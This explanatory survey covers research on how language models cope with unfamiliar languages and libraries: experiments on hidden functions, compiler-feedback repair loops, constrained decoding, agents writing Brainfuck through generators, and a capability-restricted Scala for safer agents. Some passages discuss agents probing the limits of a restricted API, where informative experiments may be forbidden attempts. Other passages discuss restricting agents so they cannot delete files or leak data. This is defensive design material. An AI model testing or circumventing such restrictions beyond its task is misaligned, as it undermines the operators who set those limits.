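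Another function checks whether a capital letter follows a lower-case one. The model tried `ABC` and got "false", which rules out a check for any capital letter, but it still concluded that the function does exactly that. There was almost no invented evidence, so the problem is quite different from the package names that models hallucinate when they write code from memory.

Some of the poor performance may come from the test itself. Models were told to keep their reasoning extremely short, and each reply was limited to 1,000 tokens. Newer models that reason at length would probably do better. Some functions may also be impossible to identify in 25 tries. Two trained programmers did identify two functions that no model had, but nobody measured human performance on the whole set.

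Ashok and colleagues lowered models' scores when they added software-testing advice to the prompt, such as trying boundary cases first. Training worked better, with rewards for informative experiments and for continuing while the hypothesis was wrong, as judged by a copy of the model that had been given the answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model then matched GPT-5-mini, though the average gain was only 0.13 on the five-point scale.

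### Finding the limits of a restricted API

These experiments suggest that a model that experiments badly will probably misjudge the limits of a restricted API, although none of them tested this. It could think the limits are tighter or looser than they are. Suppose a system blocks all websites except one package archive. An agent that tries one ordinary site and gets an error may conclude that it has no network access and give up on a task it could have finished. If it tries only the archive, it may conclude that the network is open and write a program that fails later. Both conclusions fit what the agent saw, as with the plus signs.

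Better exploration carries a risk on a live system, because the most informative experiment may be an attempt at something forbidden. In the tests, a wrong guess was harmless because the hidden Python functions had no side effects. Trying things in a sandbox first would avoid this risk, but only if the sandbox had the same restrictions and returned the refusals to the agent. The system that Mao and colleagues built stores error responses but never shows them to the agent during a task, because they didn't want it to copy failed calls. That is sensible for learning a data format, but it withholds the most useful records for learning what is forbidden.

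## How much does compiler feedback fix, and when does it stop helping?

Even without documentation, a model can learn something about an unfamiliar language or library from a compiler's error messages. On difficult Rust tasks, returning these messages to the model cut the share of programs that didn't compile from 65.9 to 20.7 percent. Most of the gain comes in the first few rounds of repair. After that, most of the remaining errors have messages that don't show how to fix them.

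### One repair loop, step by step

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give an example in Rust, a language with strict rules about memory. The task is to remove a fixed-size header from a message and record whether the header starts with "HIGH". The model's program contains these lines:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];        // points to the header inside msg
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);             // deletes the header
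let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");   // tries to read it
```

The `&` creates a reference to existing text, not a copy, so the third line would read text that the second line has deleted. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The harness compiles the program. The compiler rejects it, and its message explains that the program changes `msg` while `tag` still refers to it.
2. The harness adds the faulty program and the message to the original prompt and asks the model to try again.
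3. The model adds `.to_string()` to the first line, which makes `tag` a separate copy of the header.
4. The harness compiles the new version, which passes, and the loop ends. If it had failed, the loop would have continued up to a fixed limit, often between 3 and 20 rounds.

This error is easy to repair because the message identifies the conflict and copying the text is a standard remedy.

### How much the messages fix

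Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task. The first was translating C libraries into Rust. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 could translate about 80 of the 100 available libraries without feedback, so the researchers used the other 20. The second was writing 30 small command-line tools using libraries whose interfaces had recently changed. The loop allowed up to 20 rounds on the first task and 15 on the second.

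Compiler feedback raised the share of programs that passed their tests from about 26 to 60 percent, averaged over all models and both tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 43.3 to 85.0 percent on the changed libraries, so a strong model can fix most of the errors caused by its outdated knowledge if it can compile its code.

Some of the improvement probably comes from Rust's error messages. The compiler usually shows a function's definition when a program passes it the wrong number of arguments, and often lists the available fields when a program uses one that doesn't exist. These messages give the model a small piece of the library's documentation that is relevant to the error.

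Feedback can also help much smaller models. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 16 models 699 tasks in C and up to five rounds with a compiler. The models ranged from 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Their compile rates rose by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, and some small models did better than larger ones when both had a compiler. The researchers measured how closely each program resembled a reference solution but did not test whether it worked.

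As the ArkTS repairs showed, a higher compile rate doesn't always mean more working programs. After feedback, only 7.5 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's translations failed to compile, but 39 percent failed their tests. Nearly a third of its translations therefore compiled but were still wrong, and these produced no more compiler errors to use as feedback.

As in Cangjie, fixing one error can reveal another. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), models translated programs between languages and had one round to repair their mistakes. Codestral fixed many of the Go compiler errors about unused imports and variables, but some of those programs then turned out to have logical errors.

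*LLMLOOP* (Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much each kind of feedback helped GPT-4o-mini on 164 Java exercises. Compiler messages produced the largest single gain, raising the pass@1 score from 71.65 to 76.40 percent. Feedback from a few example tests then raised it to 79.51 percent. Automatic style checks and further generated tests together added little more than a percentage point.

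### When the message lacks the missing fact

Compiler feedback helps most when the error message identifies the fault and implies the fix. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) compared ten types of compile error by how often the program passed all its tests after feedback. For six types, such as a missing import, the rate was 12.4 to 15.4 percent. It was only 5.3 percent for undeclared variables and 7.9 percent for undeclared functions. According to the study, one local edit usually fixes errors in the first group, while undeclared names require the model to work out how the rest of the program uses them.

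For an undeclared function in an unfamiliar library, the model may also lack the right name. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, took 304 methods from public Java projects and removed the code that raises exceptions, which are a program's way of signaling an error. Models had to restore that code so that the projects' tests passed. In one failed attempt, the model knew exactly when to raise the exception but guessed the names of two methods:

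```java
// the model's version
throw new TempoDBException(result.getErrorMessage(), result.getErrorCode());
// the original
throw new TempoDBException(result.getMessage(), result.getCode());
```

If a model calls `getErrorMessage` when the method is named `getMessage`, the Java compiler reports that it cannot find `getErrorMessage` but doesn't give the correct name. Unless the model can look up the class, it can only try another name.

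The researchers measured what such missing facts cost. In the basic version, the prompt for Qwen 2.5 Coder contained only the method and the tests. In the fuller version, it also contained information from the project, such as the available methods and variables and how to construct each exception. These are the shares of tasks for which at least one of five samples passed the project's own tests:

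| Prompt | Before repair | After up to four rounds of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Method and tests only | 73.36% | 84.47% |
| With information from the project | 86.18% | 96.22% |

A single attempt with the extra information did slightly better than four rounds of repair without it. With either prompt, most successful repairs came in the first round. Scores for one sample were almost the same as for five, so the result doesn't depend on taking five samples.

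Prompts can't always include every fact in advance. Even the fuller prompt left out `getMessage`, because it didn't list the methods of objects created inside the function. The researchers had tried including those methods, but the extra text lowered scores overall.

Test feedback can be incomplete in the same way. When the researchers inspected the programs that had passed every test without repair, about a quarter behaved differently from the original code. One method was supposed to reject a video file if the post already had an embed code. The model's version accepted the file if the embed code was an empty string, and the tests missed this because the only relevant one used the string "something". Since no test failed, more rounds of feedback could not have fixed the error.

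Missing facts can also lead a model to repeat a mistake. In *TrustedCode* (2026), Danial and Khan had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten short Python functions into WhyML, a language for writing programs with specifications that software can prove. The model had up to ten tries, and after each failure it received the error log from Why3, the tool that checks WhyML.

One function computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which requires the remainder of a division. Claude first wrote the remainder operation incorrectly, then switched to the wrong division module and repeated that mistake once before finding the correct version. It needed all ten tries to sum an array, and it never produced an acceptable version of a simple sorting function.

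About half the errors came from gaps in knowledge, mainly about Why3's libraries, and roughly 30 percent were syntax errors. The model repeatedly referred to libraries that don't exist. A missing-module error rules out one name without identifying the right one, which may be why Danial and Khan found Why3's logs poorly suited to a repair loop. Their test was small, though, and the model is now old.

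A model can sometimes manage without the missing fact. In the factorial function, Claude removed its reference to a nonexistent library and wrote its own recursive function. It couldn't prove that the recursion would end, so it switched to an ordinary loop.

### Why the gains level off

A simple formula illustrates why more rounds eventually stop helping. Suppose that a share *f* of failures can be fixed from the messages, and that each try fixes such a failure with probability *p*. The share fixed after *n* tries is

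f(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* tries miss. If f is 0.8 and p is 0.6, one try fixes 48 percent of failures and three tries fix about 75 percent. No number of tries fixes more than 80 percent. A better programmer would have a higher *p* and reach the ceiling sooner, but raising the ceiling itself takes information that the messages don't contain. (These values are invented for the example.)

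Measured results have a similar shape. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, ran several existing repair tools and a plain chat loop with three low-cost models, allowing ten rounds of repair. The first three or four rounds brought most of the gains, and improvements were close to zero after rounds five to seven. This table shows how much the number of completed tasks grew in each round, relative to the round before:

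| Loop | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat loop, writing tests | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| LDB, translating code | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the first prompt | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests only as feedback | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

The last two rows come from the same tool on the same exercises. The first round of repair achieved little when the prompt included the tests from the start, but it increased the number of completed tasks almost tenfold when the model learned about the tests only by failing them. Much of that gain probably came from information about what the task required, which the other prompt already included.

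Each tool's curves looked similar whichever model it used, so Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the feedback affects the loop more than the model does. They ran most configurations only once, and stronger models might behave differently. But the curves also flattened for the newer models in the Rust experiment, where raising the limit from 15 to 20 rounds increased the share of programs that compiled by only 1.3 percentage points, from 79.2 to 80.5 percent.

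Models that reason at length before answering may benefit from more rounds of feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten tries at 32 difficult LeetCode problems in Python and Java. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept solving more problems, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini often stopped improving after one or two rounds.

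Some of that improvement may have little to do with feedback. The researchers chose the 32 problems because the models had failed them most often on the first attempt, and a model would solve some of them on a fresh attempt by luck. The study doesn't compare repair with the same number of fresh attempts.

It does show large differences between types of error. Compile errors were rare, and the models fixed 15 of 17, compared with about 35 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of programs that ran too slowly. An error counted as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some. For a slow program, the feedback was only an instruction to make the algorithm faster, so the model had to find a better one on its own. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row while passing more than 99 percent of the test cases each time.

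The formula treats each try as independent, so it is too optimistic when a model keeps making the same mistake. To prevent this repetition, the tool by Ravi and colleagues increases the randomness of the model's output whenever an error persists. That makes a different guess more likely but gives the model no new information. If the same error persists after three or four rounds, documentation for the function or rule involved will probably help more than another try.

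### Does the wording of an error message matter?

Programmers tend to skim long error messages, so compiler designers usually keep them short. Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, tested whether models would benefit from more detail. They used Shplait, a teaching language with little or no public code, and gave the models its manual. The researchers made 60 faulty versions of ten textbook programs, each with one type error, such as a list where the program needs a number. The models repaired each version with four levels of feedback, ten times at each level:

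| Feedback | Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tests only | 33.5% | 92.8% | 62.8% |
| The two conflicting types | 41.7% | 93.3% | 54.0% |
| Types and one location | 47.8% | 94.2% | 65.8% |
| Types and all expressions involved | 52.8% | 95.7% | 69.7% |

(Because of a bug, the second level sometimes included a location as well.)

The amount of detail in the feedback made a substantial difference for the small Qwen model. Claude Haiku 4.5 could fix nearly everything however detailed the feedback was, probably because it had seen many versions of these textbook programs. When the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless pair of letters, Haiku's scores fell and the feedback mattered more. Even then, Haiku did worse with the shortest type message than with failed tests alone. An unfamiliar codebase is probably closer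 to the renamed programs, since the model can't rely on having seen a similar program.

When Qwen succeeded, it was usually on its first edit, so the longer messages seem to have improved its first edits more than its ability to recover from bad ones.

More detailed error messages helped with some programs and hurt with others. One faulty program used `cons`, which adds a single item to a list, where it needed `append`, which joins two lists. With a short message that pointed to `cons`, Qwen fixed the program in all ten runs. With the full message, which also listed many other expressions, it succeeded in only two. Qwen fixed another program in none of ten runs with the shorter type messages, but in all ten with the full one.

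The full list can help because a standard, short message often points the model to the wrong line. The compiler reports where two types first conflict, and in 21 of the 60 programs the mistake was on a different line. The full list may include the right line, though among many irrelevant ones.

Once a program in this experiment passed the type checker, it also passed its tests 97.9 percent of the time. That rate is much higher than for the translations by Claude Opus 4.8, but Krishnamurthi and Flatt started from correct programs and added a single fault, while code that a model writes from scratch can have many other problems.

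### Feedback while the model is still writing

In an ordinary repair loop, the model finishes the whole file before the compiler reports a mistake near the top, and a hundred more lines may already depend on that mistake. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues developed generative compilation, which checks the program earlier.

A compiler can't normally check half a program, because it would complain about everything that is missing. The researchers therefore wrote a tool, which they call a sealor, that temporarily completes the program. Suppose the model in the header example has written this much of the third line:

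```rust
let prio = tag.
```

The sealor keeps the reference to `tag`, adds a placeholder for the function's result and closes the function with a bracket. The placeholder can have any type, so it doesn't cause a type error itself. The compiler then finds the same conflict over `msg` as it would in the finished program. The harness interrupts the model, shows it the unfinished code with the error message, and lets it start again.

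Here are the average results for all seven models on both tasks:

| | No feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback during writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that did not compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests | about 26% | about 60% | about 63% |
| Extra time per program | none | 233 seconds | 135 seconds |

The new method takes less time than ordinary feedback because the model doesn't finish files that can't compile. On average, the tool detected an error after the model had written a third of the file. The messages were also shorter, with an average of 5.5 separate errors instead of 13.8, because the model had written less code that depended on its mistake.

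The benefit varied greatly between models. GLM 5.2's test score on the changed libraries rose from 53.3 percent with ordinary feedback to 71.7 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose only from 85.0 to 86.7 percent. The score of the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, fell from 48.3 to 41.7 percent. Weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning after an interruption.

Invented names are harder to catch early than most other errors. The model might still define a missing function later in the file, so the tool has to wait before reporting it. In the slowest quarter of detections, 90.5 percent of the errors involved names, imports, methods or functions that the compiler couldn't find. For unfamiliar libraries, early feedback is therefore likely to help more with wrong arguments and types than with invented names.

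### Blocking invalid code

The system in *Decode-Time Grammars*, which limits the model to names that exist, is one example of a stricter approach called constrained decoding. Before the software accepts a token, a checker tests whether the program so far could still become valid. If not, the software sets that token's probability to zero and draws another. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* gives this unfinished TypeScript line as an example, where `num` is a number:

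```typescript
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The function `parseInt` expects text. CodeLlama would have continued a call to it with `, 10)`, which is grammatically valid but would pass a number. A type checker blocked this, and CodeLlama generated `.toString()` instead, which converts the number to text.

Checking types is important in TypeScript because only about 6 percent of the compile errors in that study were syntax errors. The method more than halved compile errors when models wrote or translated code, but it increased the number of working programs by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent. When models repaired code, it increased the number of working programs by 37 percent on average.

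*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested constrained decoding on the same six models, with more repetitions, and found that it made models worse. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters solved 72.3 percent of one set of exercises with constrained decoding and 82.3 percent without it.

The researchers attribute the ten-point loss to the checker covering only part of TypeScript. For example, TypeScript lets a function call another one that appears later in the file, but the checker rejects this. A model that was about to write such a call must instead continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and it may keep generating until it runs out of time or tokens. Such cutoffs affected only about 3.5 percent of Qwen's programs, so they can't explain the whole loss.

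Constrained decoding worked much better when the checker enforced only syntax and covered all of it, improving scores by 2.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model. When Biagiola and colleagues made the syntax checker incomplete, scores fell by as much as 97 percent. Further training on code that satisfied the incomplete type checker reduced the problem.

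Unlike a repair loop, constrained decoding also gives the model no explanation of why a token was blocked and no way to change an earlier line. In the Rust example, the fix is two lines above the point where the program becomes invalid.

It may still suit new languages better than it suits TypeScript. Most failures in Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie were syntax errors when models had no help, and a complete grammar is much easier to check than a complete type system. For a language subset, blocking forbidden features would guarantee that none appeared, but it could also push the model into unlikely code, because its training favors those features. None of these studies tested either case.

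## Why do models that fail in one attempt succeed when they can run code?

A model working as an agent can easily solve exercises that it fails when it writes a single program. Brainfuck is a programming language with only eight commands, each one character long. In published tests, GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 short Brainfuck exercises when it wrote one program for each, 5 with up to five rounds of feedback, and 79 as an agent. Running code explains some of this improvement, but more of it seems to come from agents' ability to write a Python program that generates the Brainfuck.

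### Two studies of the same exercises

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 exercises in five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as puzzles or jokes. The easiest 20 exercises include adding two numbers and reversing a string, and the hardest 20 include converting Roman numerals. A program had to pass all six tests to count as correct. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 exercises in Python.

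Besides Brainfuck, the languages were:

- Befunge-98, in which a program is a grid of characters and execution can move in four directions
- Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks
- Shakespeare, in which a program looks like a play and the dialogue does the calculations
- Unlambda, which has functions but no variables

In May 2026 GitHub listed 684,596 projects tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and between 11 and 125 with each of the others.

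Every prompt included documentation for the language. The best result was 9 of 80 exercises, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 with five rounds of feedback. No model solved anything beyond the easiest 20 exercises by any method. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. Examples can help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7 to 30.8 percent.

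In June 2026 Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same exercises to six agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. These are the shares of exercises solved, with GPT-5.4's earlier scores in the first two rows:

| Model and method | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
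|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one program | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4, five rounds of feedback | 0% | 2.5% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, agent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, agent | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, agent | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, agent | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
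| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, agent | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The researchers ran every agent three times in each language, and the number of solved exercises never varied by more than two.

Scores on familiar code did not predict these results. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in Python projects, the six agents scored within 6.6 points of each other, and Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Haiku 4.5. On the esoteric languages, the best and worst agents were 88 points apart.

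The amount of public code did not predict how well the agents did either. Brainfuck has by far the most public code of these four languages, but it was the worst language, or tied for worst, for five of the six agents. Once an agent has a language reference and an interpreter, how awkward the language is to write seems to matter more than how rare it is.

### What the agents could do

The agents worked under quite different conditions:

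| | One program | Rounds of feedback | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | No | The harness runs each version | The agent runs code as often as it likes |
| Feedback from the scoring tests | None | Inputs, expected outputs and errors | Number of tests passed |
| Attempts at the scoring tests | 1 | Up to 6 | Up to 3 |
| Files kept for later exercises | No | No | Yes |

The models in the repair loop saw which inputs had failed and what the answers should have been, while the agents had to invent their own test cases. The agents still did far better, so the quality of the feedback can't explain the gap.

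Access to an interpreter doesn't fully explain their success either. The first version of the EsoLang-Bench paper, from March 2026, also covered two agents with interpreters, GPT-5.2 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. According to the *EsoLang-Bench* website, these agents scored only about twice as high as the prompting methods, and the best result was Codex's 13.8 percent in Brainfuck. The later agents used newer models and had more demanding instructions, which told them to test every program thoroughly and to use all three submissions before giving up on an exercise.

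It is also unclear which models produced the scores without tools. The March version by Sharma and Chopra attributes the scores for one program to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, while the May revision attributes the same scores to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The agent study also lists Kimi K2.5 under the technical name `kimi-k2-thinking`. Some of the apparent gain from working as an agent may therefore come from a difference in model generation.

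The instructions may have differed in quality too. EsoLang-Bench includes a sample Shakespeare program with the line `You are 72.`, but the reference card in the agent study lists that line as invalid. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 5 to nearly 100 percent.

### A program that writes Brainfuck

A Brainfuck program has a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer to the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell is zero. This adds the current cell to the one two places to its right:

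```
[->>+<<]
```

On each pass, the loop subtracts one from the current cell, moves right twice, adds one and moves back. The code doesn't record what either cell contains, so the author has to remember that and the pointer's position throughout the program.

Adding two typed numbers is much harder than adding two cells. The program receives "12" as two characters, and one test adds 999 and 1, whose sum doesn't fit in a cell. Other tests use negative numbers. A correct program therefore has to keep each digit in its own cell, carry from one digit to the next, track the signs and turn the result back into characters.

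The two strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, dealt with this by writing generators, usually in Python. Sharma and colleagues call the strategy metaprogramming. A very small generator could look like this:

```python
cells = {"a": 0, "b": 1, "total": 2}
here = 0                        # current position of the pointer

def go(name):
    global here
    step = cells[name] - here
    here = cells[name]
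    return ">" * step + "<" * -step

def add(source, target):
    return go(source) + "[-" + go(target) + "+" + go(source) + "]"

print(add("a", "total") + add("b", "total"))
```

It prints `[->>+<<]>[->+<]`, which adds both numbers to the total. The variable `here` keeps track of the pointer, and the names in `cells` record what each cell is for. Suppose the program later needs a cell for a minus sign between `a` and `b`. In the generator, only the first line changes:

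```python
cells = {"a": 0, "sign": 1, "b": 2, "total": 3}
```

The output becomes `[->>>+<<<]>>[->+<]`. Someone writing Brainfuck directly would have to find and correct every affected arrow, and missing one would make the program read or change the wrong cell. In a program with thousands of arrows, such mistakes are very likely.

Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, and they worked. The fourth exercise was to add two numbers, and Opus's 1,884-byte program failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that gave each digit its own cell, and the library produced a 24,500-byte program that passed all six tests.

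The paper gives a second account of this exercise in a transcript from a session with looser rules. In that account, a generator also wrote the first program, which failed because it stored each number in one cell. Both accounts end with a 24,500-byte program, so it isn't certain that the failed program was hand-written. Either way, Opus succeeded after building better arithmetic into a generator it could reuse.

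Opus used the library for the rest of the run. In the transcript, it reused a greatest common divisor method from a much earlier exercise when it needed the least common multiple. A model that answers each exercise separately has to work out how to read and print numbers every time.

Generators also let models write readable instructions instead of the invisible characters that Whitespace requires. No model solved any Whitespace exercise in EsoLang-Bench, even though the prompt with examples contained working solutions to three of them, including one that prints "Hello World". The models often added visible text or formatting marks, which the interpreter rejected. Opus instead wrote an 84-line Python program that turned instructions such as `push` and `add` into the right invisible characters. Even Haiku 4.5, one of the weakest agents, solved 81.3 percent of the Whitespace exercises.

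### What happens without a generator

To test whether the generators caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues told the two strongest agents to write code directly in the target language. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 Brainfuck exercises, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Their scores also dropped sharply in Befunge-98.

The choice of Python made little difference. When the agents had to write their Brainfuck generators in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 exercises and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79.

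But the ban on generators also took away the agents' shell, the command line through which they normally run programs. Some of the drop could come from losing the shell's other uses, such as running a batch of tests or comparing two outputs. The benchmark's own command for testing a program, `python harness.py run`, is also a shell command, so the agents may have had more trouble testing their code or been unable to test it at all.

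A fairer test would give both groups a tool that runs only the Brainfuck interpreter and let only one group use generators. The difference between the groups would then come from the generators.

On the project's website, Sharma and colleagues report that the same ban barely affected scores in the other two languages, Whitespace and Shakespeare. If losing the shell were harmful in itself, those scores should have fallen too. This is partial evidence that most of the drop in Brainfuck came from having to write long, fragile programs by hand.

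According to the website, the agents solved Whitespace without a generator, but according to the paper's appendix, programs in this language have to come from one because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the invisible characters. Shakespeare is therefore the more convincing comparison. The strongest agents could write Shakespeare programs directly, and GPT-5.4 solved all 80 exercises as an agent, compared with 2 in a single attempt. Working in files, testing and revising may have been enough in that language.

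Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck exercises, up from 5 with five rounds of feedback. Longer sessions, saved files and a possibly newer model could all have contributed to the increase.

### Advice and working code

Sharma and colleagues then tried to teach the strategy to three weaker agents. One version of the prompt told the agent to write a generator, store numbers digit by digit, build reusable parts, test many kinds of input and fix the generator instead of the generated code. The other version gave the same advice and added a small library of working code, mostly from Opus's sessions. The library contained no solutions to the exercises.

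| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

With the library, Sonnet 4.6 solved as many Brainfuck exercises as Opus 4.6 had without help. Advice alone made almost no difference. The agents generally followed it and wrote generators, but the generators produced faulty code or didn't handle unusual inputs. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use such a library but not build one. Haiku usually couldn't combine the library's parts into a working program.

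This is better evidence than the ban that generators help in Brainfuck, because the agents had a shell in every version and only the prompt and the files changed. However, the library gave the agents more than a strategy, since it already contained the hardest parts of many exercises, such as arithmetic on long numbers and code to print them.

Ready-made generator code can't explain the Befunge-98 results, including GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 11 to 64, because the code for that language was only a simulator that runs Befunge-98 programs. The agents already had unlimited use of an interpreter. The Python simulator may have made it easier to run many tests from one script or to see where a program went wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

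These results also suggest a reason for the large gaps between agents. Many of the exercises require reading or printing numbers, and one library can handle that for all of them. An agent that never gets such a library to work will fail dozens of exercises for essentially the same reason. The difference between Sonnet's 12 and Opus's 64 may therefore come more from one missing library than from many separate weaknesses.

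### More runs help only some agents

The researchers limited each agent to 3, 5, 15 or 30 interpreter runs per exercise, or set no limit, to see how much testing itself contributed. Opus 4.6 improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet 4.6 improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, and Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom in both.

This resembles repair loops, where extra rounds help only if the model can fix the remaining errors. An error in Brainfuck usually shows up as a wrong number or a strange character. An agent that has tested its addition code separately can use that output to narrow down the cause, but an agent with a thousand untested `<` and `>` commands learns little from it. Weaker agents often edited the Brainfuck directly, tried a single example and submitted.

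The weaker agents didn't fail simply because they wrote less. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 exercises with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used. In Brainfuck, Opus solved more of the first 20 than Sonnet did, again with fewer tokens. Finding a reusable approach early reduced the tokens needed for later exercises.

Models don't always do better when they work as agents. In the Cangjie tests, only GPT-5 did best as an agent, while weaker models did better with a grammar sheet and a single attempt.

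### Would this work for a company's own language?

These results are encouraging for the many companies whose internal languages have no public code. A strong agent can work in a very unfamiliar language if it has a short reference and an interpreter. For a mid-level agent, a small library of tested code is likely to be more useful than a longer list of instructions. But this is an inference from two unusual languages, and the gains in Befunge-98 suggest that a good testing tool might sometimes be enough.

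The exercises were much easier than most company work. Nearly all would take only a few lines in Python, and an agent could check a program by working out the answer itself and comparing it with the program's output. The whole language fit on a reference card. A company's internal language may have hundreds of functions and undocumented rules, and a program may span many files. Running it might also change real data or take an hour, so an agent couldn't run unlimited experiments.

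Generators will probably matter less in such languages, because most already have named variables and functions. Writing Brainfuck directly was so fragile because it has neither. Shakespeare may be a closer comparison, since its programs have named characters and numbered scenes. Scores in Shakespeare still ranged from 2.5 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 100 percent for GPT-5.4, so a more structured language doesn't make weak agents reliable.

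A generator can also make code harder to maintain. Nobody could sensibly review 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that add two numbers, so a company that accepted such output would have to keep and test the Python generator as the real source code. That may defeat the purpose of using the internal language, especially if the company chose it because it is easy to read and check.

Poor tools can hinder an agent even when the language is well known. The software engineer Ronacher finds that agents struggle with Swift because the tools for building Mac and iPhone applications are painful to use. An obscure language with a fast interpreter and clear errors may therefore be easier for an agent than a popular one whose programs are hard to build and run.

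## Can models write in languages that have been cut down for safety?

An agent that can run any code it writes can delete the wrong files or send private data to a stranger. Some researchers therefore have agents write in a restricted language, whose compiler rejects forbidden actions before the program runs. In the main test, three models did slightly better at customer-service tasks in a restricted form of Scala than with ordinary tools. But the programs were short, and a later system from the same group did much worse on similar tasks.

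### Why check a program before it runs?

Most agents act through tool calls. The model outputs a request for one operation, such as looking up an order, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. If the model writes a short program instead, it can combine many operations in one step, for example by looping over all of a customer's orders. The harness then has to control what a whole program can do, which is harder than approving one request at a time.

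If the harness discovers a problem only while the program is running, the earlier steps have already happened. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, give the example of an agent that has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. The model writes:

```scala
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line returns text, which is an error. In Python, the error would appear only after the first line had changed the balance, and rerunning both lines without resetting it would subtract another 50. Scala's compiler checks both lines before either runs, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again.

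The compiler stops forbidden actions in the same way, before anything runs. Its check also covers every input the program might receive, including ones a test run would miss.

### What safe-mode Scala removes

Scala is a general-purpose language related to Java. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, describe a restricted version called safe mode and a system called TACIT, which has agents write in it. (Odersky is Scala's creator.)

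Safe mode relies on capabilities. A capability is a value that a program must hold before it can do something to the outside world, such as a handle for a particular file. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses. This works only if a program has no way to hide a capability, so safe mode removes the features that would allow it:

- unchecked type casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as another type without proof
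- annotations and library modules that switch off the compiler's checks
- reflection, which lets a running program find and call functions by name
- library functions with untracked effects, including the standard ones for printing, files and networks

Safe mode also makes programs deal explicitly with null, the value that stands for "nothing here".

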